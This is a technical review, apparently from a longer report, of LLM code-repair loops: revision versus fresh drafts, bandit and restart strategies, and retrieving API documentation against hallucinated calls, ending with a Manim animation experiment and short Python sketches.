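| 1 | 50 | 50 | 32.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 20 | 47.5 | 14.4 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 8 | 45.1 | 7.1 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 42.9 | 4.1 | 0.09 |

The overall repair rate falls by almost three quarters, although the chance of repairing any particular program has not changed. In general, if a share $w_i$ of the failed drafts has repair rate $\alpha_i$, the average rate in round t is

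$$\bar\alpha_t = \frac{\sum_i w_i(1-\alpha_i)^{t-1}\alpha_i}{\sum_i w_i(1-\alpha_i)^{t-1}}.$$

In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, the repair rate fell from 0.34 in the first round to 0.14, 0.12 and 0.04 in the next three.

Selection should shrink the gains from later retries for any method, including one that ignores the failed program and tries again. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) found this pattern in small models given up to eight retries per problem. About half of the total improvement came in the first two retries, whether the model saw its failed program or started from the task alone. By the seventh retry, there was almost nothing left to gain.

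But selection can't account for everything. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, about 38 per cent of the drafts that never recovered stayed the same wrong program for ten attempts. A model can try a different program even when the problem is hard, and those rounds were wasted because an unchanged program is certain to fail the same test.

Repetition rose from the 38 per cent seen when the model received only a critique to about 49 per cent when the prompt also contained the full history of revisions. Including the history made no significant difference to the overall recovery rate, but it lowered the rate by 7.5 percentage points on APPS-Comp, the competition-level problems. Models seem to treat the code in their prompts as something to continue, even when it comes from failed attempts.

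### Revision against new drafts at equal cost

If a model tends to repeat a bad program, it may do better without seeing that program at all. In 2023, Olausson and colleagues set up the comparison on which later studies build. They organised each run as a repair tree. The task is the root, $n_p$ first drafts branch from it, and each failed draft gets $n_{fr}$ revisions, each with its own explanation of the fault. They count the programs in the tree as

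$$k = n_p + n_p n_{fr}$$

and compare its pass rate with that of k independent drafts.

On APPS, a set of programming problems from introductory to competition level, GPT-4 did best with many first drafts and few revisions of each. With ten drafts and one revision of each, the pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent drafts. With two drafts and ten revisions of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 independent drafts. A larger set of first drafts is more likely to include one that is nearly right.

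Even the best trees had only a modest advantage, at most 8 per cent for GPT-4 on APPS, 10 per cent for Code Llama on HumanEval and 3 per cent for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval. On APPS, GPT-3.5 gained slightly, and only with the largest numbers of first drafts. At small budgets, new drafts were often as good as revisions or better. Olausson and colleagues found it hard to predict which would do better, because both are more likely to succeed on easy tasks.

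This way of counting treats every program as needing the same compute and leaves out the text of the explanations, which favours revision. Olausson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis counting generated tokens instead, and the overall trends stayed the same.

They also found that the main limit on revision was the quality of the explanation of the fault. When a stronger model wrote the explanations, revisions by Code Llama and GPT-3.5 beat both the revisions they made from their own explanations and their independent drafts at every budget tested. The comparison does not show whether the stronger model would have done better by writing the programs itself, so it does not establish that the combination is worth using.

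People wrote even better explanations. Sixteen participants explained the faults in 40 failing GPT-4 programs, two explanations per program, and GPT-4 wrote 25 revisions from each explanation.

| Problem level | Repaired with GPT-4's explanation | Repaired with a person's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

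Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 from the human participants. The participants sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. These results are for 2023 models, and the share of wrong explanations has probably fallen since, but the size of the effect shows how much a loop can lose by acting on a wrong explanation.

### Small models do better without their old code

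Verma's experiment tests what each part of a revision prompt contributes. After a failed draft, the model got up to eight retries with one of four prompts: the original task alone, the failed program with a notice that it was wrong, the failed program with the real test output, or the failed program and test output with an instruction to diagnose the fault first. The table gives the percentage of 378 problems solved on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests.

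| Qwen2.5-Coder model | First draft | New drafts | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, revision with test output improved accuracy over the first draft by 12.2 percentage points, while writing new drafts improved it by 18.3. New drafts also used the fewest output tokens at every model size. By 7 billion parameters, the difference in accuracy between new drafts and the best kind of revision was no longer significant, but revision with a diagnosis used about two and a half times as many tokens as new drafts.

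Verma attributes this to anchoring, in which the old program keeps the model close to its old approach. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33 to 68 per cent of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14 per cent when it did not. Prompt length does not seem to be the problem, because adding solved examples from other tasks had no measurable effect on first drafts. İşcan's small models also did worse when they saw only their failed code than when they started again.

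The penalty was largest for models whose first drafts were worst. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, which solved 20 per cent of problems at first, scored 13.8 points lower when it was shown its failed program than when it started again, while Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored only 1.9 points lower. Across six configurations, the correlation between first-draft accuracy and penalty was 0.96. Six configurations are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because a better model's failed draft is usually a better place to start.

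Arimbur's comparison of revision with independent drafts fits this pattern, since only the smallest of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with independent drafts. Revision used fewer tokens with all four models, and less than half as many with the 70-billion-parameter Llama (112,000 against 231,000). The comparison was slightly uneven because word choice was more random in the independent drafts than in the revisions.

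Even with a larger model, though, some kinds of revision are not worthwhile. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. The repair method used test results to identify the most suspicious lines and had the model rewrite only those. Each failed program got 16 such edits and 16 entirely new drafts. Among 177 suitable failures from three models, new drafts solved 40 that the edits did not, and the edits solved 3 that new drafts did not. In 48.9 per cent of the edits, the model wrote the removed lines back exactly as they had been.

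The edits averaged 22 tokens, against 371 for a new draft, but 16 edits together solved fewer cases than a single new draft. The exception was Gemma 4, which showed no clear difference. Jha's method also gave the model less information than an ordinary loop does, because it used the test results to choose which lines to rewrite but did not include the results in the prompt. The experiment is evidence against confining a model to a few suspicious lines, but it provides little evidence about showing a strong model an error message and letting it rewrite the whole program.

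Many incorrect programs produce no visible failure for a correction loop to use. In Jha's main study, 212 of the 488 failed programs passed every visible test, so a system that revises code only after a visible failure would have accepted all 212.

### Choosing the next program to work on

A system can decide before each model call whether to revise an existing program or write a new draft, based on the results so far. Tang, Hu and colleagues, in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (2024), treat this decision as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds must divide the coins between the machine that looks best and others that might be better. Here each program is a machine, and revising it is a pull of the lever. A pull wins if the revision passes every test. Otherwise, the revision becomes another machine.

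Their method, REx, starts with the fraction of tests that a program passes, h, and counts the failed revisions made from it, N. It represents the program's unknown chance of a successful revision by a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}\big(1 + Ch,\; 1 + C(1-h) + N\big).$$

The constant C sets the weight given to the test results. Before each call, the system draws a random number from each program's distribution and revises the program with the highest number. This is called Thompson sampling. An empty program represents the option of writing a new draft, and its distribution is Beta(1, 1 + N), where N is the number of failed drafts so far.

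The whole procedure fits in a few lines of Python:

```python
from collections import Counter
from random import betavariate

def search(task, C=20):
    pool = [None]                  # None means "write a new draft"
    fails = Counter()
    while True:
        def draw(p):
            good = 0 if p is None else C * p.passed
            bad = 0 if p is None else C * (1 - p.passed)
            return betavariate(1 + good, 1 + bad + fails[p])

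        choice = max(pool, key=draw)
        result = revise(task, choice)
        if result.passed == 1:     # every test passes
            return result
        fails[choice] += 1
        pool.append(result)
```

A working system would also stop when its budget runs out.

Suppose the model has written two drafts. Draft A passes 80 per cent of the tests and draft B passes 40 per cent. With C = 20, the options look like this:

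| Option | Failed attempts from it | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise A | 0 | Beta(17, 5) | 0.77 |
| Revise A | 10 | Beta(17, 15) | 0.53 |
| Revise A | 20 | Beta(17, 25) | 0.40 |
| Revise B | 0 | Beta(9, 13) | 0.41 |
| Write a new draft | 2 | Beta(1, 3) | 0.25 |

The mean is (1 + Ch)/(2 + C + N). (The paper prints 2C instead of C in the denominator, which does not match its own distribution.) A starts well ahead, but after 20 failed revisions its mean is just below B's. Because the system chooses by random draw, it can pick other options before then. Leaving B aside, the chance that a new draft's number is higher than A's is 2 per cent at the start, 11 per cent after 10 failed revisions of A and 22 per cent after 20. In practice A's revisions would also join the pool, and the system would soon switch to any that passed more tests.

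Tang and colleagues tested REx with budgets of up to 300 calls against simpler rules, such as always revising the program that passes the most tests. REx needed about half as many calls on competition-level APPS problems and a fifth to a half as many on a set of software-verification tasks, but it saved no calls on introductory APPS problems. With a large budget, it solved only modestly more problems than the alternatives. Its main advantage was that it did well across all the tasks with similar settings, whereas the best number of first drafts for a fixed tree varied between kinds of task. Tang and colleagues sometimes found that fewer drafts worked better on APPS, contrary to Olausson and colleagues' advice.

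The fraction of tests passed is a crude guide to how close a program is to being correct. A program may fail one test in five because of a wrong comparison or because its whole algorithm is unsuitable. Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Make Every Expansion Count*, train a small model to distinguish such cases. In their system, CodeTriage, the main model describes several possible edits in words before it writes any revised code. The small model takes the test output, the diagnosis and each proposed edit, and estimates how many revisions a fix would take if it started with that edit. The system tries the most promising edit first, whichever program it belongs to.

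A good rule saves calls but adds little to the number of problems solved. To compare rules fairly, Sharony and colleagues generated complete repair trees in advance and replayed each rule on the same trees. On these trees, all of which contained a fix, CodeTriage found one after an average of 11.54 revisions, compared with 14.59 for the best earlier rule, a form of tree search, and 16.54 for picking edits at random. In a more realistic test with eleven other models, which included programs that might have no reachable fix, CodeTriage solved 84.8 per cent of problems within 16 revisions and REx solved 83.8 per cent.

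### Restarting after a set number of rounds

A simpler rule is to revise for a while and then start over. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, choose the moment by fitting a curve to the gains from successive attempts:

$$E(t) = E_0e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Here E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t, $E_0$ is its starting value and λ is the rate at which it decays. Effectiveness has dropped by θ per cent after

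$$t_\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{100}{100-\theta}$$

attempts, rounded up to a whole number. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ was 1.11 on HumanEval. A drop of 50 per cent gives 0.69/1.11 = 0.62, so the restart comes after one attempt. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, which gives 1.5 and a restart after two. At the restart, the system clears the conversation and gives the model only the original task.

Adnan and Kuhn compared restarting with continuous revision in nine models, allowing six attempts with each method. Restarting after a 50 per cent drop raised the share of problems solved from 72.6 to 82.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 84.1 to 92.1 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Seven of the nine models improved, and the other two each solved one fewer problem. Restarting later, after an 80 per cent drop, improved all nine, although several solved only a few more problems.

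These results show that continuous revision wasted attempts, but they don't show that the formula finds the best moment to stop. Adnan and Kuhn calculated and tested the restart points on the same benchmark, HumanEval. They also did not test six independent drafts. These might have matched or beaten a single restart for Llama 3.1 8B, since that model did better with independent drafts than with continuous revision in Arimbur's comparison.

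The decay curve is also an imperfect guide to when to restart, because part of the decline comes from selection. The problems that remain unsolved are harder, and a new draft faces the same difficulty. A restart is the better choice if, on these problems, a new draft is more likely to pass than another revision with the same amount of compute. The first-draft pass rate for all problems overestimates a new draft's chance of passing on the unsolved ones. To get a better estimate, a developer can take problems that remain unsolved after two or three rounds, give half of them another revision and half a new draft, and compare how many pass in each group.

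If the model returns the same program twice, a restart is justified, because another round with the same prompt is unlikely to help. A low pass rate among first drafts also favours new drafts over revisions. A precise error message that the model has not yet seen, however, is a reason to revise at least once more.

### Agents that run for hundreds of steps

None of these experiments tested a coding agent that works for hundreds of steps. Kiecker and colleagues did not test an agent, but they expect repair limits to matter for agents because loops inside an agent can trigger many expensive model calls.

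The closest evidence concerns reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) tested four models on three sets of problems in two programming languages. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving over successive rounds, while the models without built-in reasoning levelled off early. Adnan and Kuhn saw a similar pattern in two versions of Phi-4, where revision added 22 percentage points for the reasoning version and 10 for the ordinary one. However, the reasoning version started 24 points lower, probably in part because its answers were harder to parse, so some of its gain may have come from fixing formatting errors.

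Starting afresh also loses more after a long run. A new draft of a short function takes a few hundred tokens, whereas restarting an agent discards everything it has learned about the code. Jha cites work by Luan and colleagues, who replayed failed runs of systems in which several models cooperate up to a chosen point and continued from there. Doing this with an intervention aimed at the symptoms of the failure repaired 20.15 per cent of 536 failures, while rerunning without guidance repaired 6.90 per cent. In long runs, then, returning to an earlier point with a specific correction may be better than either continuing or starting over.

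A limit of three or four rounds does not apply to an agent's steps, because a round is a complete attempt at a program followed by a check, while a step may only open a file or run a single test. In a simple loop, the model often gets the same failed assertion again, but an agent can also collect new information between edits, for instance by printing a variable or reading the code that calls a function. This can improve the next edit's chances of success.

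The limit is more likely to apply to the parts of an agent's run where it keeps editing one function against one failing test and gets no new information. It would be sensible to cap the number of edits since the last new evidence or newly passed test, and to let the size of the task determine the total number of steps. This is an inference from short loops and needs testing on agents.

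## Looking up API documentation while writing code

Documentation can fix mistakes like the opening example's call to `statistics.average`, a function that doesn't exist. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) calls these library hallucinations and matches them to Python's error types. An invented library causes a `ModuleNotFoundError`, an invented function an `AttributeError` or `ImportError`, and an invented parameter or wrong data type a `TypeError`.

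Documentation does little to help fix logical faults. The wrong comparison in `count_long` did not come from a misunderstanding of Python, so no page about Python would correct it. A description of existing code also can't supply a requirement that the code doesn't meet. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) tested this with OpenWiki, a tool that generates documentation for agents. In one task, OpenWiki accurately described the code's current behaviour, which depended on the order of its rules, but the task required different behaviour. The agent did no better with this description than with no documentation.

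### Why models invent calls

Models invent calls most often for functions that are rare in their training data. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, measured this with 622 short tasks, each requiring one call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. They counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code. They classed functions with at most 10 appearances as rare and those with more than 100 as common. To check a call, they built a dummy function with the same arguments as the real one and tested whether it accepted the call. This test catches wrong names and missing arguments, but not wrong values. The table gives the percentage of valid calls, with HumanEval scores for comparison.

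| Model | HumanEval | Common functions | Medium | Rare functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 31.4 | 84.4 | 37.3 | 11.6 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 44.2 | 88.8 | 57.3 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 52.5 | 90.2 | 70.0 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 93.7 | 78.7 | 38.6 |

StarCoder2-3B solved about a third as many HumanEval problems as GPT-4o, yet it came within 10 points of GPT-4o on common functions. On rare functions, even GPT-4o got most calls wrong, so general programming skill evidently can't make up for not having seen the function.

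Models also make mistakes when a library has changed. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) presents 328 Python problems covering 26 libraries, and each solution must run under a specified version of the library. For example, version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn replaced the `bw` parameter of its violin plot with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, but GPT-4o mini still used `bw`. Most of the versions date from 2021 to 2023, so the models had probably seen the right form during training, along with older or newer ones. The strongest models still solved only about half of the problems.

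### Three ways to find the right page

The simplest method is name lookup, in which the system lists the calls in a draft and fetches the entry for each one. In Python this takes a few lines:

```python
import ast, inspect, statistics

draft = "statistics.average(scores)"
for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(draft)):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Attribute):
        entry = getattr(statistics, node.attr, None)
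        print(node.attr, inspect.getdoc(entry) if entry else "not found")
```

Name lookup works well when the draft calls the right function with the wrong arguments. Here it prints `average not found` because the draft invented that name, and the message doesn't show which function to use instead. If the draft calls a real function that does the wrong job, name lookup returns that function's page, which makes the mistake look correct.

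Text search can find a page without the function's exact name. The system compares a query, such as the task description or the faulty call, with every page and returns the most similar ones. BM25, a widely used method, scores pages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Embedding models instead convert the query and each page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compare those. Either method might find `mean` from a query containing `average`, because Python's entry for `mean` includes its common name, the average.

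Keyword search fails when the query and the right page have little wording in common. *CodeRAG-Bench* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024) was an early large comparison of search methods, using about 34,000 pages of Python library documentation. On a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards placing the right page near the top, BM25, a keyword method, scored 5.2 and 6.7 on two sets of library problems, while the best embedding models scored 33.1 and 37.1.

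Another experiment produced much better search results, but under unusually easy conditions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, had models complete single lines of code using four less common Python libraries. In most settings, BM25 placed the right page among the top five for 72 to 94 per cent of tasks. But they had built each task from a code example on the page the search was meant to find. When they deleted the examples from the pages, none of the three search methods found the right page for more than 33 per cent of tasks. When they replaced the unfinished code with a request in ordinary English, BM25 found the right page for 31 per cent.

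Similar pages can also mislead the model, even when the search returns the right page. In one task that needed the function `starts_with`, BM25 returned the right page along with the page for `ends_with`, and the model chose `ends_with`. It chose `starts_with` when it received only the right page.

When a model writes its own queries, it can search again if the results are poor. Coding agents work this way, but they tend to search for what they already expect to find. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in GPT-5.6 Luna when it wrote programs with established libraries. Luna searched the files for function names it expected, so it never used features it didn't recall. In 24 per cent of trials where the prompt only asked it to use the library and write little code, Luna never opened the library.

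A more detailed prompt that told Luna to read the documentation produced simpler programs, but not more correct ones. Their average simplicity score rose from 48.7 to 60.4, while the share of tests passed stayed at about 85 per cent. Correctness probably did not improve because Orlanski and colleagues chose problems that a model could also solve without the library, so an agent that missed a useful function could write its own version.

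Agents vary widely in how often they look up documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found at least one use of documentation in 63 per cent of 380 Claude Code sessions and 37 per cent of 43 Codex sessions. The sessions may have involved different work, so these figures do not show which agent is better at looking things up.

Access to a search tool doesn't guarantee better code. Misra and colleagues tested three models in an agent framework with three web search tools. Without the ability to run code, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 44 to 47 per cent of the problems, about the same as its 45 per cent from a plain prompt. GPT-4o solved 24 to 34 per cent, compared with 49 per cent from a plain prompt. The framework also changed how the models worked, so search may not have caused GPT-4o's drop. Letting the agents run their code raised the score in eight of the nine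 combinations of model and search tool.

More specialised tools supply current documentation directly. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared a coding agent with and without one such tool, Context7, and traced the failures without it to libraries that had changed since the model was trained. In one case, the agent left out the `bedrock/` prefix, which the current library needed to identify the model's provider. An agent might not search for a requirement like this, because the old form looks complete.

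### What to put in the prompt

Once the system has found a page, it can include all or part of that page in the prompt. Jain and colleagues tested this with StarCoder2-3B and a search that always returned the right page.

| Added to the prompt | Average length (tokens) | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.8% |
| Function name | 36 | 52.7% |
| Description | 79 | 53.2% |
| Name and list of arguments | 53 | 86.8% |
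| Description and list of arguments | 95 | 87.1% |
| Full page | 685 | 88.8% |

The list of arguments gave nearly all the benefit of the full page at less than a tenth of its length. This is partly because the scoring checked only whether the function would accept the arguments. A model that has to choose the right values may need more of the page.

Chen, Chen and colleagues ran the completed code and compared its output with the expected result. Averaged over four models, the pass rate for the data library Ibis rose from 19 per cent without documentation to 57 per cent with the five pages ranked highest by BM25 and 74 per cent with only the right page. For the far more popular Pandas, the corresponding rates were 56, 80 and 91 per cent.

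One study concluded that code examples were the most useful part of a documentation page. When the prompt contained only the correct page, deleting its example lowered the pass rate of the strongest model tested, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, from 79–90 per cent to 56–84 per cent, depending on the library. But in these tests the example contained the line the model had to write, so part of the benefit came from copying the answer.

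A fairer test used 133 functions from the machine-learning library Ivy, and the example on the documentation page differed from the task. The table gives the pass rates in per cent.

| Model | No page | Full page | Page without its example | Example only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 55.6 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.6 | 79.0 | 82.7 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6 | 69.2 | 79.7 | 61.7 |
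| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44.4 | 66.2 | 78.2 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 57.9 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 74.4 |

An example alone was better than nothing, but four of the five models did better when the page had no example. The models often copied details that didn't fit. In one task the right setting was `'SAME'`, but the page's only example used `'VALID'`, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B copied it. The model got it right after the researchers added four more examples, two with each setting. The exception among the five was a reasoning model, which could adapt an example to a different task. For weaker models, an accurate list of arguments seems safer than a single example.

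Long documentation pages can hurt a model's performance even when they fit in its context window. Wang and colleagues added library documentation to HumanEval problems, few of which need a library. The model scored 17.7 per cent with full pages and 32.9 per cent when they split the pages into short pieces before searching. Most of the added text was irrelevant to the problems, so the result mainly shows that a small amount of irrelevant text does less harm than a large amount.

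### Before the draft or after an error

A system can retrieve documentation before the first draft or only after something fails. Retrieving it before the draft doesn't use up a correction round, and it can prevent faults that the tests would miss, such as calling `statistics.mean` on an empty list, which raises an error. But at that point the system can base its search only on the task description. After an error, it can also use the faulty call, and it has evidence that the model needs the documentation.

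Misra and colleagues' results show how documentation before the draft compares with error feedback after it, though they did not test retrieval after an error. In one setting, the models received the three documentation pages that best matched the problem. In the other, they wrote a draft without documentation and, if it failed, revised it with Self-Debug, using the result of a visible test. The table gives the percentage of problems whose programs passed the hidden tests.

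| Model | No help | Documentation before the draft | Feedback after a failed draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.8 | 37.8 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 52.1 | 64.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1 | 55.2 | 65.9 |

Error feedback gave a higher score than documentation for all eleven models tested with both. Small models gained much less from documentation than from error feedback. GPT-4.1 nano improved by 4 points with documentation and 34 with error feedback.

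The comparison favours feedback in several ways. The search found only about half of the relevant pages in a collection of just 536 documents. Only feedback gave the model a second attempt. The visible test targeted the exact behaviour that had changed between versions. In the seaborn problem, the failed check's message even contained the two correct parameter names, so a model that received it would not have needed the documentation.

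Some of the improvement from feedback came from programs that passed the visible tests without solving the whole problem. GPT-4.1's first drafts passed the visible tests on 49.1 per cent of problems and the hidden tests on 48.5 per cent. After feedback, the figures were 76.8 and 63.4 per cent. Documentation describes more than the tested case, so adding it to the feedback might narrow the gap between visible and hidden results. Misra and colleagues did not test this, though a later experiment with 17 models combined documentation with renderer feedback.

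### When the wrong page does harm

Documentation can also make a model get a call wrong that it would otherwise get right. Jain and colleagues tested this with a search that returned one page per task, which was the right page half the time. Adding this page to the prompt raised the share of GPT-4o's calls that were valid from 38.6 to 47.9 per cent for rare functions, but lowered it from 93.7 to 54.6 per cent for common ones.

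The net effect depends on how often a program uses each kind of function. Suppose GPT-4o writes 100 calls, 80 to common functions and 20 to rare ones. At the measured rates, the expected numbers of valid calls are:

| | Common (of 80) | Rare (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 74.9 | 7.7 | 82.6 |
| One page for every call | 43.7 | 9.6 | 53.3 |
| Change | −31.2 | +1.9 | −29.4 |

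Looking up every call gains about 2 valid calls and loses 31. More generally, let r be the share of calls to rare functions, g the gain in their validity rate and h the loss for common functions. The overall change is

$$rg - (1-r)h,$$

which is positive only if r is above h/(g + h). For GPT-4o, g is 0.094 and h is 0.390, so more than 81 per cent of the calls would have to be rare. For StarCoder2-3B, which gained 34.5 points on rare functions and lost 17.1 on common ones, the threshold is 33 per cent. As with revision, a stronger model has more correct answers to lose.

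A program that uses a company's private library may consist almost entirely of calls the model has never seen, so it could exceed either threshold, but ordinary data-processing code probably would not. About 43 per cent of the tasks in Jain and colleagues' benchmark involve rare functions, so its overall averages make constant retrieval look better than it would be for most programs.

The experiment's design probably explains some of GPT-4o's loss. The prompt contained a single page and told the model to use it as a reference, so the model could take a wrong page as an instruction to call the wrong function. StarCoder2-3B recovered some of its loss on common functions when it received two or more pages. In Misra and colleagues' study, GPT-4o received three pages from a similarly unreliable search and gained 3 points, although it had fewer correct answers to lose there.

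A more accurate search also reduces the harm that documentation can do. On common functions, StarCoder2-3B needed the right page more than 80 per cent of the time to match its score without documentation. But even the right pages may add little for a library the model knows well. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o hand-checked pages for the data-science problems in DS-1000, its score fell from 52.7 to 51.2 per cent. On problems from the 20 least-used libraries in another set, its score rose from 20.7 to 27.6 per cent, but these scores imply that the group contained only 29 problems and that GPT-4o solved two more of them.

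### Looking up only what the model does not know

A system can avoid most of this damage by retrieving documentation only when the draft suggests that the model needs it. Jain and colleagues first made this decision by looking up the function's name. The model writes a call, and the system searches for documentation only if the function isn't in its index.

With StarCoder2-3B, this removed the harm that constant retrieval did to calls to common functions. Of these calls, 85.4 per cent were valid, compared with 84.4 per cent without documentation and 67.3 per cent with constant retrieval. For rare functions, 36.0 per cent were valid, compared with 11.6 per cent without documentation and 46.1 per cent with constant retrieval. Some of the potential gain was lost because the check can't detect a call that uses a real function that is wrong for the task, or the right function with the wrong arguments.

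They then added a check of the model's confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, and a function name usually consists of several pieces. The system takes the lowest of these probabilities and retrieves a documentation page if it is below 0.8. If a model writes `delete_message` in pieces with probabilities of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.55, the system looks for documentation because 0.55 is below the threshold, even though the function exists.

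With both checks, GPT-4o needed documentation for 3 per cent of the calls to common functions and 51 per cent of those to rare ones. The share of its calls that were valid rose to 94.2 per cent for common functions and 55.4 per cent for rare ones. In the example with 100 calls, that gives 86.4 valid calls, about 4 more than without documentation and 33 more than with constant retrieval. The four other large models in the test also scored higher overall with selective retrieval than with constant retrieval or none, although DeepSeekCoder-33B still lost 3.4 points on common functions.

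The confidence check requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. Both checks also add a delay because the model must write a draft before any search. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) instead describes a system that measures in advance which functions a model doesn't know, stores the results, and uses them to choose the documentation for each task. This makes sense for a fixed library that many people use with the same model, but the system has to repeat the measurement for each new model.

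### Old habits and the wrong version

Even the right documentation page may conflict with what the model learned in training. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to eight Python libraries, all released after the 11 models they tested had finished training. The models received either a short note about the change or the note plus the full documentation, and had to write an example using the updated function.

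With only the note, 74.6 per cent of the programs contained some attempt to follow the change, and 42.6 per cent of those ran. Adding the documentation raised the figures to 92.9 and 66.4 per cent. Multiplying each pair shows that roughly 32 per cent of all programs both attempted to follow the change and ran with the note alone, compared with 62 per cent with the documentation. Fewer programs may have been correct, since a program can run without an error and still fail tests.

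Models had the most trouble with changes to an existing function. With documentation, 58 per cent of the programs that attempted such a change ran, compared with 77 per cent of those that had to replace an outdated function with a different one. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a familiar function name leads the model to use the parameters it learned in training. Two models did worse with the documentation. Of 128 modified functions, GPT-4o mini produced working examples for 94 with the note alone and 87 with the documentation added, while CodeLlama-13B's total fell from 44 to 17.

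Asking the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised the share of attempts that executed from 66 to 74 per cent, and most of the gain came from the check. The check is easy to add, but agents may not do it unprompted. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* examined 3,033 interactions with documentation and did not observe agents checking their results. The models in Ashik and colleagues' study are small or old by current standards, so newer ones may follow the documentation more reliably.

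Following documentation for a different version from the one installed can introduce a fault. A model that reads the current seaborn page will write `bw_adjust`, but an older installed version may accept only `bw`. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduced VersionExec, a test of this problem in which programs have to run under an older version of a library. It also cites LibEvolutionEval, an earlier benchmark in which documentation for the right version improved code completion. That evidence is limited because, according to *LibEvoBench* (2026), most functions in the earlier benchmark did not change between versions, and its scoring mixed version errors with other invented names.

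*LibEvoBench* also warns against relying on version numbers to detect these changes. Small updates are not supposed to break existing code, but developers don't always follow this convention. A documentation index therefore needs to record which versions each function's entry applies to.

For Python, a system can avoid much of the problem by reading function signatures and built-in help from the installed library, as the name-lookup code above does for help text. Both come from the version that will run the program, but they are sometimes incomplete. Some functions accept any named argument and pass it on to other code, so their signatures don't show which arguments work. For those functions, the system still needs the documentation for the installed version.

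## An experiment with 17 models, a renderer and API documentation

Manim is a Python library for making mathematical animations. The user describes a scene in code, and the library renders it as a video. Manim is difficult for language models because they have to place objects on a screen and put events in order, using functions that are rare in their training data. This makes it a good setting for measuring what documentation adds to error messages.

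*Training and Agentic Inference Strategies for LLM-based Manim Animation Generation* (Silva, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for 17 open models of 0.5 to 30 billion parameters. The study tested three versions of each model: the original (called untrained here because it had no extra training on Manim), one after SFT, and one after SFT followed by RL. The training set had 317 examples. The RL reward combined how closely the program resembled a human-written reference program with how closely its video resembled the reference video.

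Each version wrote animations for the 100 test requests in ManimBench, a dataset that pairs human-written Manim programs with descriptions of the videos they produce. Each model's three versions were tested under three conditions, making nine combinations: no correction loop, a loop that returned renderer errors, and a loop that returned renderer errors and documentation. When there was a loop, the model nearly always had one round to repair its program. The experiment also included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model for comparison, both without further training.

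The two most important scores are render success, the share of programs that produce a video, and visual similarity, which compares that video with the reference on a scale from 0 to 100. Visual similarity combines SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, with the similarity of their CLIP embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what an image shows.

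### From failed render to revised program

In outline, the loop looks like this in Python:

```python
def animate(request, rounds=1, use_docs=True):
    code = model(request)
    ok, log = render(code)
    for _ in range(rounds):
        if ok:
            break
        prompt = [request, code, log[-10:]]
        if use_docs:
            prompt += [parameters(c) for c in manim_calls(code)]
        code = model(prompt)
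        ok, log = render(code)
    return code
```

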